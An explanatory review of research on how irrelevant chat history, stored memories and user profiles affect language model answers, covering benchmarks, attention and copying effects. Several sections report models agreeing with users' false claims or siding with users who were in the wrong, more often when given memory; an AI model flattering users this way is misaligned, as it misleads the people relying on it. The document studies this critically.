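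A self-contained message can still be on the same subject as the ones before it. Someone can ask three separate questions about Python in a row, and the answer to the first may be useful background for the third. The share of self-contained messages also depends on the sample, which included only longer conversations in a few broad areas such as coding, education and creative writing.

Material from earlier turns can carry over into a new answer. In one conversation, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a two-dimensional map. The code measured the distance between data points with a formula called Jaccard. Two turns later, the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, another method for the same purpose. GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard setting when its earlier code was in the input, but wrote a standard t-SNE function when it wasn't. Huang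 and colleagues count the carried-over setting as a bug because, they write, it doesn't work with the t-SNE program in scikit-learn, a popular code library. GPT-5 scored the reply with the Jaccard setting 3 out of 10 and the other reply 8.

The example is weaker than it looks, since scikit-learn's t-SNE accepts Jaccard distance, and the formula suits the user's yes-or-no data. Another of their cases is more convincing. A user received a long function for splitting up a table of texts, then later asked for a different function that would take a single piece of text. With the full history, the model repeated the old function almost unchanged and never wrote the new one. When one-sentence summaries replaced its earlier replies, it wrote the requested function.

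In both cases the earlier turns were related to the request, but the model copied too much from them. Huang and colleagues found that keeping earlier replies can also lower accuracy on maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece, and Şenol (2026) found the same in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*.

### When half of the history still matters

Sometimes part of an earlier turn is out of date and part is essential, so the model should neither keep nor delete the whole turn. For example, a user might show a chatbot a video of a kitchen and ask what colour the kettle is, then show another video and write "same question for this one". The model needs the old question but has to ignore the old answer. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 7,000 such tasks with video and audio.

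Half of the tasks apply an earlier question to new material, as in the kettle example. In the other half, the user asks a new question about earlier material while something else is on screen or playing. Each task has an easy and a hard version with the same correct answer. When the question is old, the earlier video supports the same answer as the new video in the easy version and a different answer in the hard version. When the material is old, the current video offers a weak competing answer in the easy version and a strong one in the hard version.

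Thirteen models took the test on the kinds of material they can process. When Sun and colleagues put the question and the right material together in one message, the median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7 percent. When the models had to find one of the two in the conversation, it was 72.3 percent. In conversations of five turns, the median scores were:

| What the model has to use | Easy version | Hard version |
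|---|---|---|
| Old question, new material | 79.5 | 48.5 |
| New question, old material | 78.9 | 19.9 |

The drop from 93.7 to 72.3 percent is not measured against a no-history baseline, and without the history the model could answer these requests only by luck. The gap between the easy and hard versions comes closer to measuring the harm from irrelevant material, because both versions require the same part of the history and differ mainly in how misleading the rest is.

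Forgetting the earlier question doesn't explain most of the errors. When asked, Qwen3-Omni correctly repeated the question in 96.8 percent of the hard cases, but it answered the question correctly for the new material in only 81.8 percent. When Sun and colleagues restated the question in the final message, accuracy rose to 95.2 percent. Removing the outdated answer from the history had no such benefit, and it lowered accuracy for two of three models. The outdated answer therefore seems to have caused less trouble than the need to connect a question from one turn with a video from another.

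For questions about older material, Sun and colleagues replaced the more recent, competing video with a different one and kept everything else the same. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy barely changed, from 52.6 to 51.7 percent, but the share of its answers that matched the replacement video rose from 0.1 to 36.5 percent. Many of its wrong answers therefore described the video the user had shown most recently.

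Some newer models do much better. In the hardest condition, a five-turn conversation with a new question about old material and a strong competing video, Qwen3-Omni scored 19.5 percent and its successor Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash scored 74.6. Part of that gap may arise because Sun and colleagues used Qwen3-Omni to find tasks on which history had a measurable effect, which probably made the final set especially hard for that model. The misleading video still lowered Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's score by about 19 points, from 93.8 percent when the competing video was weak.

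## Do true but irrelevant memories of the right user do harm?

A chatbot with stored memory can also bring up facts from conversations that ended months ago. Suppose a user once mentioned being vegetarian and now asks why ice floats. The model explains that water expands as it freezes, then adds that this is handy to know when freezing tofu. The user's diet is remembered correctly and is up to date, but it is irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this over-personalization, the use of personal information where it doesn't help or doesn't belong.

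The remark about tofu is clumsy, but the physics is as good as it would have been without memory. Many studies of over-personalization count how often personal facts turn up in the wrong place. A model without memory has no such facts to mention, so it scores almost perfectly, and adding memory can only lower the score. To show that memory made the model worse, researchers have to measure something that memory could also have improved, such as the answer's correctness or how useful people find it.

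Models given irrelevant facts about a user very often work them into their answers. There is less evidence that the answers become worse, mainly a small loss of accuracy on factual questions and a greater tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

### Deciding which preferences to ignore

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, tested whether models can tell which preferences matter to a request. They wrote 20 everyday scenarios, which GPT-4.1 expanded to 100 and turned into about 800 short requests. For each request they chose one of three labels and had GPT-4.1 work backwards to user preferences that fit it:

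- Ignore: the preference should have no influence, such as a love of horror films when the user is planning a family holiday.
- Support: the preference could improve the answer, but general suggestions are fine too, such as a taste for spicy food when the user wants a restaurant.
- Dominate: the answer has to respect the preference, such as vegetarianism when the user wants a restaurant.

The resulting benchmark, RPEval, contains 8,255 request-preference pairs. Annotators checked about 1,000 of them and kept 953 for testing, 691 of which have the Ignore label.

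In one test, the model only had to choose the right label. In another, it wrote an answer, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the answer treated the preference as the label required. The prompt included a reminder that some preferences might not suit the context. The table shows the percentage of correct results when every preference was irrelevant.

| | Labels one preference correctly | Labels three to eight preferences, all correctly | Leaves one preference out of a written answer |
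|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86 | 75 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 12 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

The three larger models let the irrelevant preference into at least 92 percent of their written answers with the reminder, and about as often without it. Almost all of the single-preference results are even-numbered percentages, which suggests that each is based on about 50 requests. If so, the sample is large enough to show the gap between people and models, but GPT-5's lead over Qwen2.5-7B in the first column is only three requests.

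Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results support this only in part. The smallest model was best at ignoring irrelevant preferences in its written answers, but it recognized the fewest of them when it labelled preferences one at a time.

To classify the mistakes, they collected error types from earlier research and checked them against 200 interactions, half of them failures of a commercial assistant. They settled on five:

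- Filter bubble: the answer offers only what fits the preference. A parent asked for vegetable dishes for a child, and because the parent liked protein, GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls and beef salad.
- Redundant information: the answer mixes general and personal suggestions when the user needs only one kind. A packing list for a camping trip with a dog included stylish bowls to match the user's taste in tableware.
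- Under-personalization: the answer neglects a preference that matters. A user who dislikes films over two hours received three longer ones.
- Low feasibility: the preference makes the advice impractical.
- Verbose generation: the answer keeps repeating the preference.

Filter bubbles and redundant information were common, while under-personalization was rare. The clearest harm is in an example of low feasibility, in which a user wanted a weekend drive suitable for children and the stored memory recorded a liking for challenging routes. GPT-4.1 proposed an unpaved road, a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall and a trek through a stream. A model without the memory would probably have suggested something safer. But RPEval's scores don't include a condition without memory, so they can show that models used memories inappropriately but not that they performed worse than they would have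 with no memory.

### The same models with and without memory

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *OP-Bench*. They treated each of 20 speakers from LoCoMo, a collection of long, multi-session conversations, as the user of a chatbot. They had a language model write requests to test for three problems.

The irrelevance requests are unrelated to the user's memories, as when someone who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Some are "baiting" requests that only seem related, such as a basketball player asking how a friend can recover from a muscle pulled while jogging.

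In the sycophancy requests, the user invites the model to agree when it shouldn't. In one, an engineer at an electric car company asks whether everyone should switch to electric cars immediately, since they produce zero emissions "in all cases". In others, the user pushes an extreme opinion or asks whether the chatbot remembers something the user never told it.

For repetition, the user asks a series of different questions about one interest. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the replies, so more varied replies score higher.

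Hu and colleagues tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems. The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the models, where higher is better. Simple retrieval searches the old conversations directly, while MemU also summarizes them.

| Test | GPT-4o mini, no memory | Simple retrieval | MemU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
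| Irrelevant request | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 | 99.6 | 69.0 | 25.7 |
| Baiting request | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 | 95.2 | 40.2 | 22.4 |
| False fact | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 | 88.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| Extreme opinion | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 | 87.8 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
| False memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 46.3 |

Every score fell when the models had memory, but the drops don't all mean the same thing. The first two rows measure inappropriate use of memory, so the scores without memory are close to perfect almost by definition. Less variety isn't necessarily worse either, since replies that mention the same facts about a user will resemble one another.

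The false-fact row is stronger evidence of harm because the false claim is in the request with or without memory, so a model without memory can also accept it. With memory, GPT-4o mini's score for resisting such claims fell to less than half its no-memory baseline. Resisting false claims matters to users, and the drop is consistent with the rise in inappropriate agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with matched profiles.

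Some of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the memories. The prompt included an instruction to use memories, when relevant, to make the reply "personalized and engaging". In one published example, the user asks for budgeting strategies that anyone could use. The memory text before the question covers adoption, painting and gender identity, and ends with instructions not to violate any of these preferences and to explain how the reply avoids doing so. A model that follows the second instruction has to mention the preferences.

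Hu and colleagues also chose the requests in a way that favours a large effect. For each request, annotators compared a reply written with memory to one written without it, and kept the request only if the reply with memory was inappropriate by comparison. They kept 1,700 of 4,289 candidates. Because the requests were selected this way, the scores don't measure how often memory spoils replies in ordinary use.

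Hu and colleagues report that memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. The 61.1 percent drop, for Qwen3-235B, doesn't match the model's scores on the separate tests, which give a drop of about 51 percent when weighted by the number of requests.

### Retrieved, but not needed

The memory systems in OP-Bench returned stored items even when the request had nothing to do with them, and most of these items had low similarity to the request. The systems could supply up to five items per request, and a search for the closest five will always return five, even if none are relevant, unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

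A minimum similarity score would help with the question about HTTP but not with the baiting requests, for which MemU's retrieved items had an average similarity of around 80 percent. The basketball player's memories are close in subject to the question about a friend's pulled muscle, but they don't bear on the friend's recovery. Feng and colleagues found the same limitation when they sorted preferences into their three labels using similarity alone, which was right 36 percent of the time, barely better than the 33 percent expected from guessing.

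Hu and colleagues also measured attention. When a language model produces a token, it combines information from the earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. Because memories are usually much longer than requests, they compared the average weight per token:

ratio = (attention to memory / tokens in memory) / (attention to request / tokens in request).

If 600 tokens of memory receive 60 percent of the attention and 20 tokens of request receive 1 percent, each memory token receives 0.1 percent on average and each request token 0.05 percent, a ratio of 2. In Qwen3-8B, the only model the researchers analysed this way, the average ratio was above 2 on every kind of test. They call this "memory hijacking" and think it may directly cause over-personalization.

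Attention weights show which parts of the input the model drew on at a given step, but not how that information affected the answer. Later layers can cancel or overwrite what an earlier one picked up, and a token with a small weight can decide the answer. High attention to memory isn't in itself a sign of error, either. If a vegetarian asks for a restaurant, the model should pay attention to the stored diet. To link the ratio to over-personalization, researchers would need to show that it is higher when the model misuses a memory than when it uses one well.

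In one illustration from Hu and colleagues, the model paid more attention to the request after a relevance filter had replaced the memories with a note that there was no relevant context. They took this as a sign that the filter works, but the model had hardly anything else to attend to. Comparing replies with and without memory gives better evidence of cause than measuring attention, because it shows how changing the input affects the reply.

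### Do irrelevant profiles make correct answers wrong?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test accuracy most directly, in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave models a user profile with ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. They then asked questions whose answers don't depend on the user, taken from three existing tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). They rephrased the questions conversationally to encourage personalization.

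The profile lowered accuracy on these questions by up to 4.3 percent compared with no profile in the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correct answers don't depend on who is asking, so this is a real loss, but it is small. A model that had answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would get about four more wrong. The 4.3 percent drop was also the largest among nine combinations of model and test, so the typical loss was smaller.

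The effect on what the answers mentioned was much larger. Wang and colleagues gave 13 models factual questions along with a profile that had no bearing on them, and GPT-5.1 rated how far each answer stayed free of irrelevant personal references. Without a profile, every model scored at least 99.4 out of 100. With one, the scores were:

| Developer | Model and score with an irrelevant profile |
|---|---|
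| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini 97.3, GPT-5.4 86.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash 79.8, Flash Lite 47.6, Pro 10.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B 60.0, 14B 53.0, 8B 55.5, 4B 46.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 70B 45.5, 8B 40.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 12.0 |

OpenAI's models were the most restrained, and Anthropic's were among the least restrained. Size had no consistent effect. The larger model did better in the Llama and Claude pairs, but GPT-5.4 did worse than its mini version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than the cheaper Flash. More capable models are therefore not consistently worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences.

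A low score here means the model used the user's profile inappropriately, not that its answer was wrong. When an invented user asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly but then compared it to crime statistics, because the profile described a retired police officer. When asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro included condolences for a dead grandparent in its answer, because the profile mentioned an inheritance.

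Annotators didn't seem to mind irrelevant references much. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the usefulness of the answers at 3.1 without a profile and 3.4 with one, even though the average score for avoiding such references fell from 99.9 to 50.9. But the annotators were not the people in the profiles. Someone who had just lost a grandparent might find condolences in a finance lesson kind, or might be upset by them.

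Retrieved conversations did much less damage than profiles, and every model scored at least 84.8 with them. The profile was always in the prompt, but for conversations, a program first decided from the request alone whether any memories were needed, which probably kept most of them out.

Wang and colleagues also looked at requests for advice, where a profile can be relevant but may lead the model to leave out good options. They compiled a list of answers to each question and had a language model mark those useful to each invented user. On average, models mentioned 81.3 percent of the useful options without a profile and 43.5 percent with one. When users asked about ways to earn extra income, models steered people aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and suggested consulting less often to people in poor health. Annotators rated the answers given with a profile almost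 as useful as those without, at 4.5 compared with 4.6. The narrower range could still be a real loss, because readers can't easily notice which options an answer leaves out.

Profiles also increased the model's tendency to side with users who were in the wrong. Wang and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the community had decided they were. Gemini 2.5 Flash took the user's side in 67.5 percent of these cases without a profile, and more often with one. As with the false facts in OP-Bench, performance was already poor without personal information and got worse with it.

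### Different reasoning is not always worse reasoning

Many requests for advice have no single correct answer, so accuracy can't measure how a memory affects the response. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measured changes in a model's written reasoning. They collected 422 open questions that involve trade-offs and that their annotators judged not to depend on who is asking. Each model answered with no memory and then with a statement about the user, such as their age, occupation or disability.

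A language model sorted every step of the reasoning into one of 11 categories under four headings: social, practical, protective and personal. The researchers then lined up the two sequences of categories in the way that produced the fewest mismatches:

drift = mismatches in the best alignment / number of steps in the longer sequence.

For example, suppose the reasoning without memory has a protective step, then two practical steps, then a social one. If the reasoning with memory differs only in starting with a personal step, one of the four steps is mismatched and the drift is 0.25. Fang and colleagues also used a second measure, which includes how often each category appears, and it gave nearly the same ranking of conditions.

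A model's reasoning varies somewhat even when the prompt doesn't change, so measuring the effect of added text required knowing how much drift was normal. Adding meaningless filler to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's drift by 11 percent, which was not significant. Mentioning a major event such as a bereavement raised it by 78 percent. Statements about the user had an effect between these two.

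All ten kinds of personal information caused more drift than normal variation did in all four models tested. The effect was between 0.75 and 0.98 standard deviations for Qwen3-4B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and between 0.35 and 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. If drift follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 means about two thirds of the answers with memory drifted more than the average answer without it. Being transgender and having a disability had some of the largest effects.

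These results establish that irrelevant facts change what models write, but a change can be for the better. For example, a model asked about a dispute at work might reason about legal risk without memory and about the user's feelings with it, and either could be good advice. The drift score would be the same if the memory had led the model to replace a weak argument with a strong one.

Some of the facts may also have been relevant. One of Fang and colleagues' examples of drift that should not occur involves someone with a disability in a dispute at work, but a disability can affect that person's legal position. Their annotators removed 13 percent of the question-attribute pairs as too closely related, but people could reasonably disagree about some that remained.

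When Fang and colleagues trained small models to drift less, the version with the least drift wasn't always the most helpful. One version of Gemma 2 2B drifted less than another (0.186 versus 0.261) but was rated less helpful (2.78 versus 3.40 out of 5).

Fang and colleagues write that people found the answers with memory less helpful and more often distracted, even though many still looked sound. That would mean performance fell below the no-memory baseline. The drift scores measure only change, and the researchers describe them as "auditable risk signals rather than direct evidence of harm". The signals are still worth following up, because a system that reasons differently for disabled users when the question doesn't require it may be treating them unfairly, even if each answer is acceptable on its own.

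### When unrelated conversation makes little difference

If irrelevant history did harm in general, removing it should improve performance. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such improvement, though in a different task, where models judged whether another assistant's reply made proper use of what the user had said earlier. Each of the benchmark's 403 scenarios has a long conversation, a final request, a good reply and a reply with one deliberate error, such as following a requirement the user had since dropped.

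For 50 scenarios, the researchers deleted either the messages that mattered or the same number of unrelated ones. The table shows percentages averaged over five judges. A pair counts as correct if the judge accepted the good reply and recognized the error in the bad one.

| What the judge saw | Errors recognized | Good replies wrongly rejected | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 64.4 | 12.4 | 64.0 |
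| Unrelated messages removed | 62.8 | 14.4 | 60.8 |
| Relevant messages removed | 60.8 | 67.6 | 19.6 |
| Final request only | 46.0 | 20.8 | 38.8 |

Removing unrelated messages slightly lowered the scores. The 3.2-point drop in correct pairs is 8 judgements out of 250, so it may well be chance, but there is no sign that those messages had been doing harm. The full conversation, including the unrelated messages, also scored 25 points higher than no history. This is evidence that unrelated messages don't push performance below the no-history baseline, at least for judging.

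Messages that seem unrelated may also supply context. When the judges saw only the messages marked as evidence and the final request, they wrongly rejected 24 percent of the good replies. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the judges erred because part of the conversation was missing. For instance, a judge might think a detail in the reply had no basis when the user had mentioned it in a deleted message.

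The result may not carry over to chatbots that write answers. A judge checks a finished reply and doesn't need to personalize anything, while a chatbot with a profile in its prompt is often instructed to personalize. The deletion was also limited, because it could leave other unrelated messages in the conversation.

PersEvalBench also raises doubts about how much over-personalization bothers people. Two human annotators recognized 94.4 percent of the replies that ignored relevant information, but only 62.5 and 50.0 percent of those that used information where it didn't belong. One such reply, about where to hold an anniversary dinner, compared the choice of restaurant to the user's rule of only seeing original artists in concert. The annotators may have overlooked some of these errors or found them harmless.

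Language models also make mistakes as judges. Kimi K2.5, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, rejected almost a quarter of the good replies. RPEval, OP-Bench and the 13-model evaluation all rely on such judges, so their rates of inappropriate use are estimates. The researchers compared their judges with people. Agreement was strong for RPEval, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and annotators accepted about 90 percent of the judge's ratings of irrelevant references in the 13-model evaluation. The correlation was only about 0.68 for OP-Bench, so small differences between its memory systems may not be meaningful. A drop from 99.9 to 38.0, however, is much too large for judge error to explain.

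## Why does irrelevant history mislead a model?

Irrelevant history may lower a model's score by leaving less attention for the request. The model may also copy words or habits from the history, or interpret the request as part of that unrelated conversation. In an ordinary chat, the model's own earlier replies may cause some of the harm, whether or not they are relevant to the request.

These explanations imply different results. If length causes the harm, equally long meaningless filler should hurt performance as much as a real conversation. If the model copies from the history, its wrong answers should contain material from it. If the model misreads the request, it should give good answers to the wrong question. If the model's own earlier replies cause the harm, blanking them out should help even when all the user's messages stay in the prompt.

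### Attention spread thin

A language model calculates its attention weights from a score for each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. If token i has the score sᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ).

If one relevant token has an attention score of 4 and n irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, the relevant token's attention weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + n). That is about 0.52 when n is 50 and 0.10 when n is 500. Each irrelevant token gets little attention, but 500 of them together get 90 percent of it. The relevant token would then need a score of 6.3 to get back to 0.52, and another 2.3 points for every further tenfold increase in irrelevant tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth in a more general form.

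In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that attention must eventually spread out like this in any model that uses this formula with a fixed vocabulary. They also trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at that size, but became more even as they kept doubling the number of items.

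The toy score of 4 is realistic. When Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models about 4,000 tokens of computer code, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 and 5.8. With a gap of 5.7, a single token among 4,000 can receive at most about 7 percent of the attention. But a model has many attention heads, components that each compute their own set of weights, and the largest gap in the smaller Gemma was 14.8, enough for a head to put nearly all its attention on one token in 4,000. The proof therefore shows what happens as the input grows without limit, but it doesn't establish whether a few thousand tokens of old conversation will make an answer worse.

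### Does length do harm without content?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested length separately from content in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They used school mathematics, exam questions, programming problems and a task that involved adding three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into the information needed to solve it and the question, then put filler between the two.

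The first filler was a collection of essays. With inputs of up to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 percent lower than with short inputs. The model could evidently find the information and still fail to use it.

Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and later masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy on the short problems and how many percentage points it changed with masked filler.

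| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, short | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, short | 3,750 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | −11.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −5.0 | −34.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | −1.7 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | −11.3 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −4.7 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −5.5 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.3 | −7.9 |

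This is strong evidence that length can do harm without any distracting content. It is also evidence that thinly spread attention isn't the only reason, because masked tokens receive no attention and so can't draw it away from the relevant ones. The filler changed only the distance between the information and the question. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models with a positional bias, so they handle some distances worse than others.

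Distance doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy either. When the researchers put the blank spaces before the whole problem, so that the information stayed next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral. The model could attend to the spaces in that version, so thinly spread attention may have contributed.

Larger commercial models were much less sensitive. With 30,000 blank spaces between the information and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school mathematics, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on exam questions, and still added the numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics and lost less than 4 points on the exam and programming questions. The published figures for Claude are hard to trust because the rows for two different tasks are identical.

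Length can't account for most of the losses from irrelevant history. Most of the performance drop that Hankache and colleagues found after unrelated chats was already present at 4,000 tokens, and on the news task, another person's category labels alone lowered performance as much as full articles did.

### One irrelevant sentence is enough

An older experiment showed that one irrelevant sentence can make a model much less accurate. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school mathematics problems and wrote many versions of each, adding one such sentence to every version. An OpenAI model of the time, prompted to work step by step, solved 95.0 percent of the original problems but only 72.4 percent of the altered ones.

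In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar and each bar lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The problem also included an irrelevant sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model wrote that Maria buys a new bar every ten months and answered $960. With another, it multiplied 8 by 12 and answered $96, a mistake that doesn't use the neighbour's ten months. An irrelevant sentence can therefore supply a wrong number or disrupt the reasoning in less obvious ways.

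The model's accuracy was 80.7 percent when the added sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, but 63.1 percent when it was close to the topic of the problem. Both kinds are a single short sentence, so length can't explain the gap. The model could still solve almost all of the problems. When Shi and colleagues let it try each one 20 times, it got 99.7 percent of them right at least once.

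The 22.6-point drop is probably somewhat larger than the true harm, because the researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had already solved. A model will solve some problems partly by luck, and any change to the wording could make it fail on those.

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the shopping experiment, varied the amount of irrelevant material in arithmetic problems. The researchers generated the problems from diagrams of linked quantities, which let them add quantities that the solution doesn't need. On problems with five steps of reasoning, raising the number of irrelevant quantities from one to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43 to 19 percent and GPT-4.1's from 26 to 2 percent.

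A solution counted as correct in this test only if every step was right. Accuracy on the final answers fell less, partly because the arithmetic had only five possible results, so a guess would be right one time in five. The comparison also starts from one distraction instead of none, so it shows that more distraction does more harm but not how far scores fell below those with no distraction. With 100 problems in each condition, drops of 24 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

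Yang and colleagues report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractions, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok-3-Beta on five-step problems. This formula is less reliable than the finding that accuracy steadily declines, because it doesn't fit the scores above. It predicts that a fifteenfold increase in distractions would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or nearly four, but the actual rate rose from 57 to 81 percent.

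Lee and colleagues found that subject matter had a similar effect on newer reasoning models. When the irrelevant text was more similar to the question, the models were less accurate and used more reasoning tokens. Longer irrelevant text didn't make the reasoning longer, which suggests that the models were checking whether similar text might be useful. But the researchers combined random documents, random chats and passages written to mislead. The texts most similar to the question were probably mostly the misleading passages, so the trend may be partly due to how those passages were written rather than their similarity to the question.

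They also measured attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking on very simple questions that included an irrelevant sentence. One question about a cat and a dog, for example, mentioned the animals' probable weights. The model attended much more to the irrelevant sentence when it answered incorrectly. As with the attention measurements in OP-Bench, this is a correlation. The distraction may cause the error, or the model may attend to it because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

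### Copying from the context

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment.

In one test, the model had to complete a statement about the colour of mangoes on the inside. This statement followed a related one (bananas are white inside), an unrelated one (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a single random word, such as "Promotion". In all five models tested, "white", "Ottawa" and "Promotion" were more likely to be the next word if they had already appeared in the context. The probability of such words often rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

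This is a smaller effect than it sounds, because the words usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001. Even after a hundredfold rise, a model will hardly ever describe a mango as "Promotion". A word that was already a plausible answer needs a much smaller rise to become the model's answer. Copying could therefore help explain why irrelevant text on a related subject tends to do more harm than text on a completely different one.

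False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Telling the model that Japan is in Africa raised the probability that it would put Greece in Africa by more than telling it that Japan is in Asia raised the probability that it would put Greece in Asia. But some irrelevant statements helped. Without context, Llama 3.1 8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, its top choices included "Spanish". The added sentence showed what kind of answer was wanted, and a random Reddit thread may have done the same in the voting task.

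Niu and colleagues then searched for a small set of attention heads that they could switch off to reduce the copying, and tested the result on facts they hadn't used in the search. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Each test prompt contained a false statement about one country, such as Moscow being the capital of Germany, followed by a question about another. Normally, the statement raised the city named in it from an average rank of 1,757th to 38th among the model's possible next words. With the 36 heads switched off, the city rose only from 1,707th to 1,290th. Other abilities, such as translation and spelling correction, declined by at most about 3 percent.

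This is the most direct evidence for any mechanism inside the model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect nearly disappeared. But the correct capital had an average rank of 1 in every condition, with or without the false statement. Switching off the heads reduced the pull of the wrong word on questions the model was already answering correctly, so the result doesn't show that doing so would fix wrong answers. The number of relevant heads also varied, from 30 for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products, so copying doesn't depend on one fixed set of heads. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than the models behind most commercial chatbots.

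A model might also copy features of earlier replies in the conversation, such as their length and layout. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the median length of new replies fell by about a quarter. GPT-5.2 may have been copying in the same way when it carried the Jaccard setting over from one plotting program to another.

The best evidence of copying in a conversation comes from the video test by Sun and colleagues, where many of Qwen3-Omni's wrong answers changed to match whichever misleading video was in the history. Copying would explain this, but so would the model misunderstanding which video the user meant.

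### Reading the request in the wrong conversation

Suppose a user opens a chat with "Can I put it in the dishwasher?" and forgets to attach a photo. With no history, a good model would ask what "it" is. If the prompt also contains another person's conversation about a cast-iron pan, the model may reply that the dishwasher would make it rust, which is correct for the pan but useless if the user meant a plastic lunchbox. "Send me the figures in the usual format" could go wrong in a similar way. If the other person always asked for bullet points in French, the user might get those instead of the spreadsheet they expected.

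*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a theory in which the things mentioned in a conversation have a running ranking, and a pronoun refers to the highest-ranked one that fits, whatever the speaker had in mind. By that rule, "it" in this prompt means the pan, so in a sense the model hasn't made a mistake. The error is in the software that put the wrong conversation in the prompt, and a model that was better at following conversations might be more likely to give the wrong answer.

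There is little direct evidence about how often this happens. *It Depends* (2025), the closest study, tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on conversations where the user could plausibly mean more than one thing. In its examples, a model sometimes asks for clarification and sometimes attempts an answer. Requests for simplified language made the models worse at using common sense to infer what the user meant. But each request came with its own conversation, so the study doesn't measure how much another person's history would hurt performance.

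A model may also treat text as relevant because somebody supplied it. This is usually reasonable, since people rarely include facts in a question for no reason, and school mathematics problems seldom contain numbers that the solution doesn't need. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this by telling the model to solve school mathematics problems and to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information". Accuracy on the altered problems rose from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. The first half of the instruction made no significant difference by itself, so the improvement seems to have come from the permission to ignore information.

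The instruction recovered about a quarter of the 22.6-point loss. Part of the harm therefore seems to depend on how the model treats the extra text, not only on its presence. The other three quarters may have remained because the model still couldn't tell which sentence was irrelevant, or because recognizing it wasn't enough.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the same assumption causes more trouble when models work as agents. They gave their models tools for searching and calculating. Compared with the same models without tools, the agents scored higher on clean problems but lower when the input contained irrelevant text. Lee and colleagues think that agents rely too heavily on what the prompt and tools supply, then carry an early mistake through the later steps. This is plausible, but the experiment compared only the scores, and using tools also adds text and opportunities for error.

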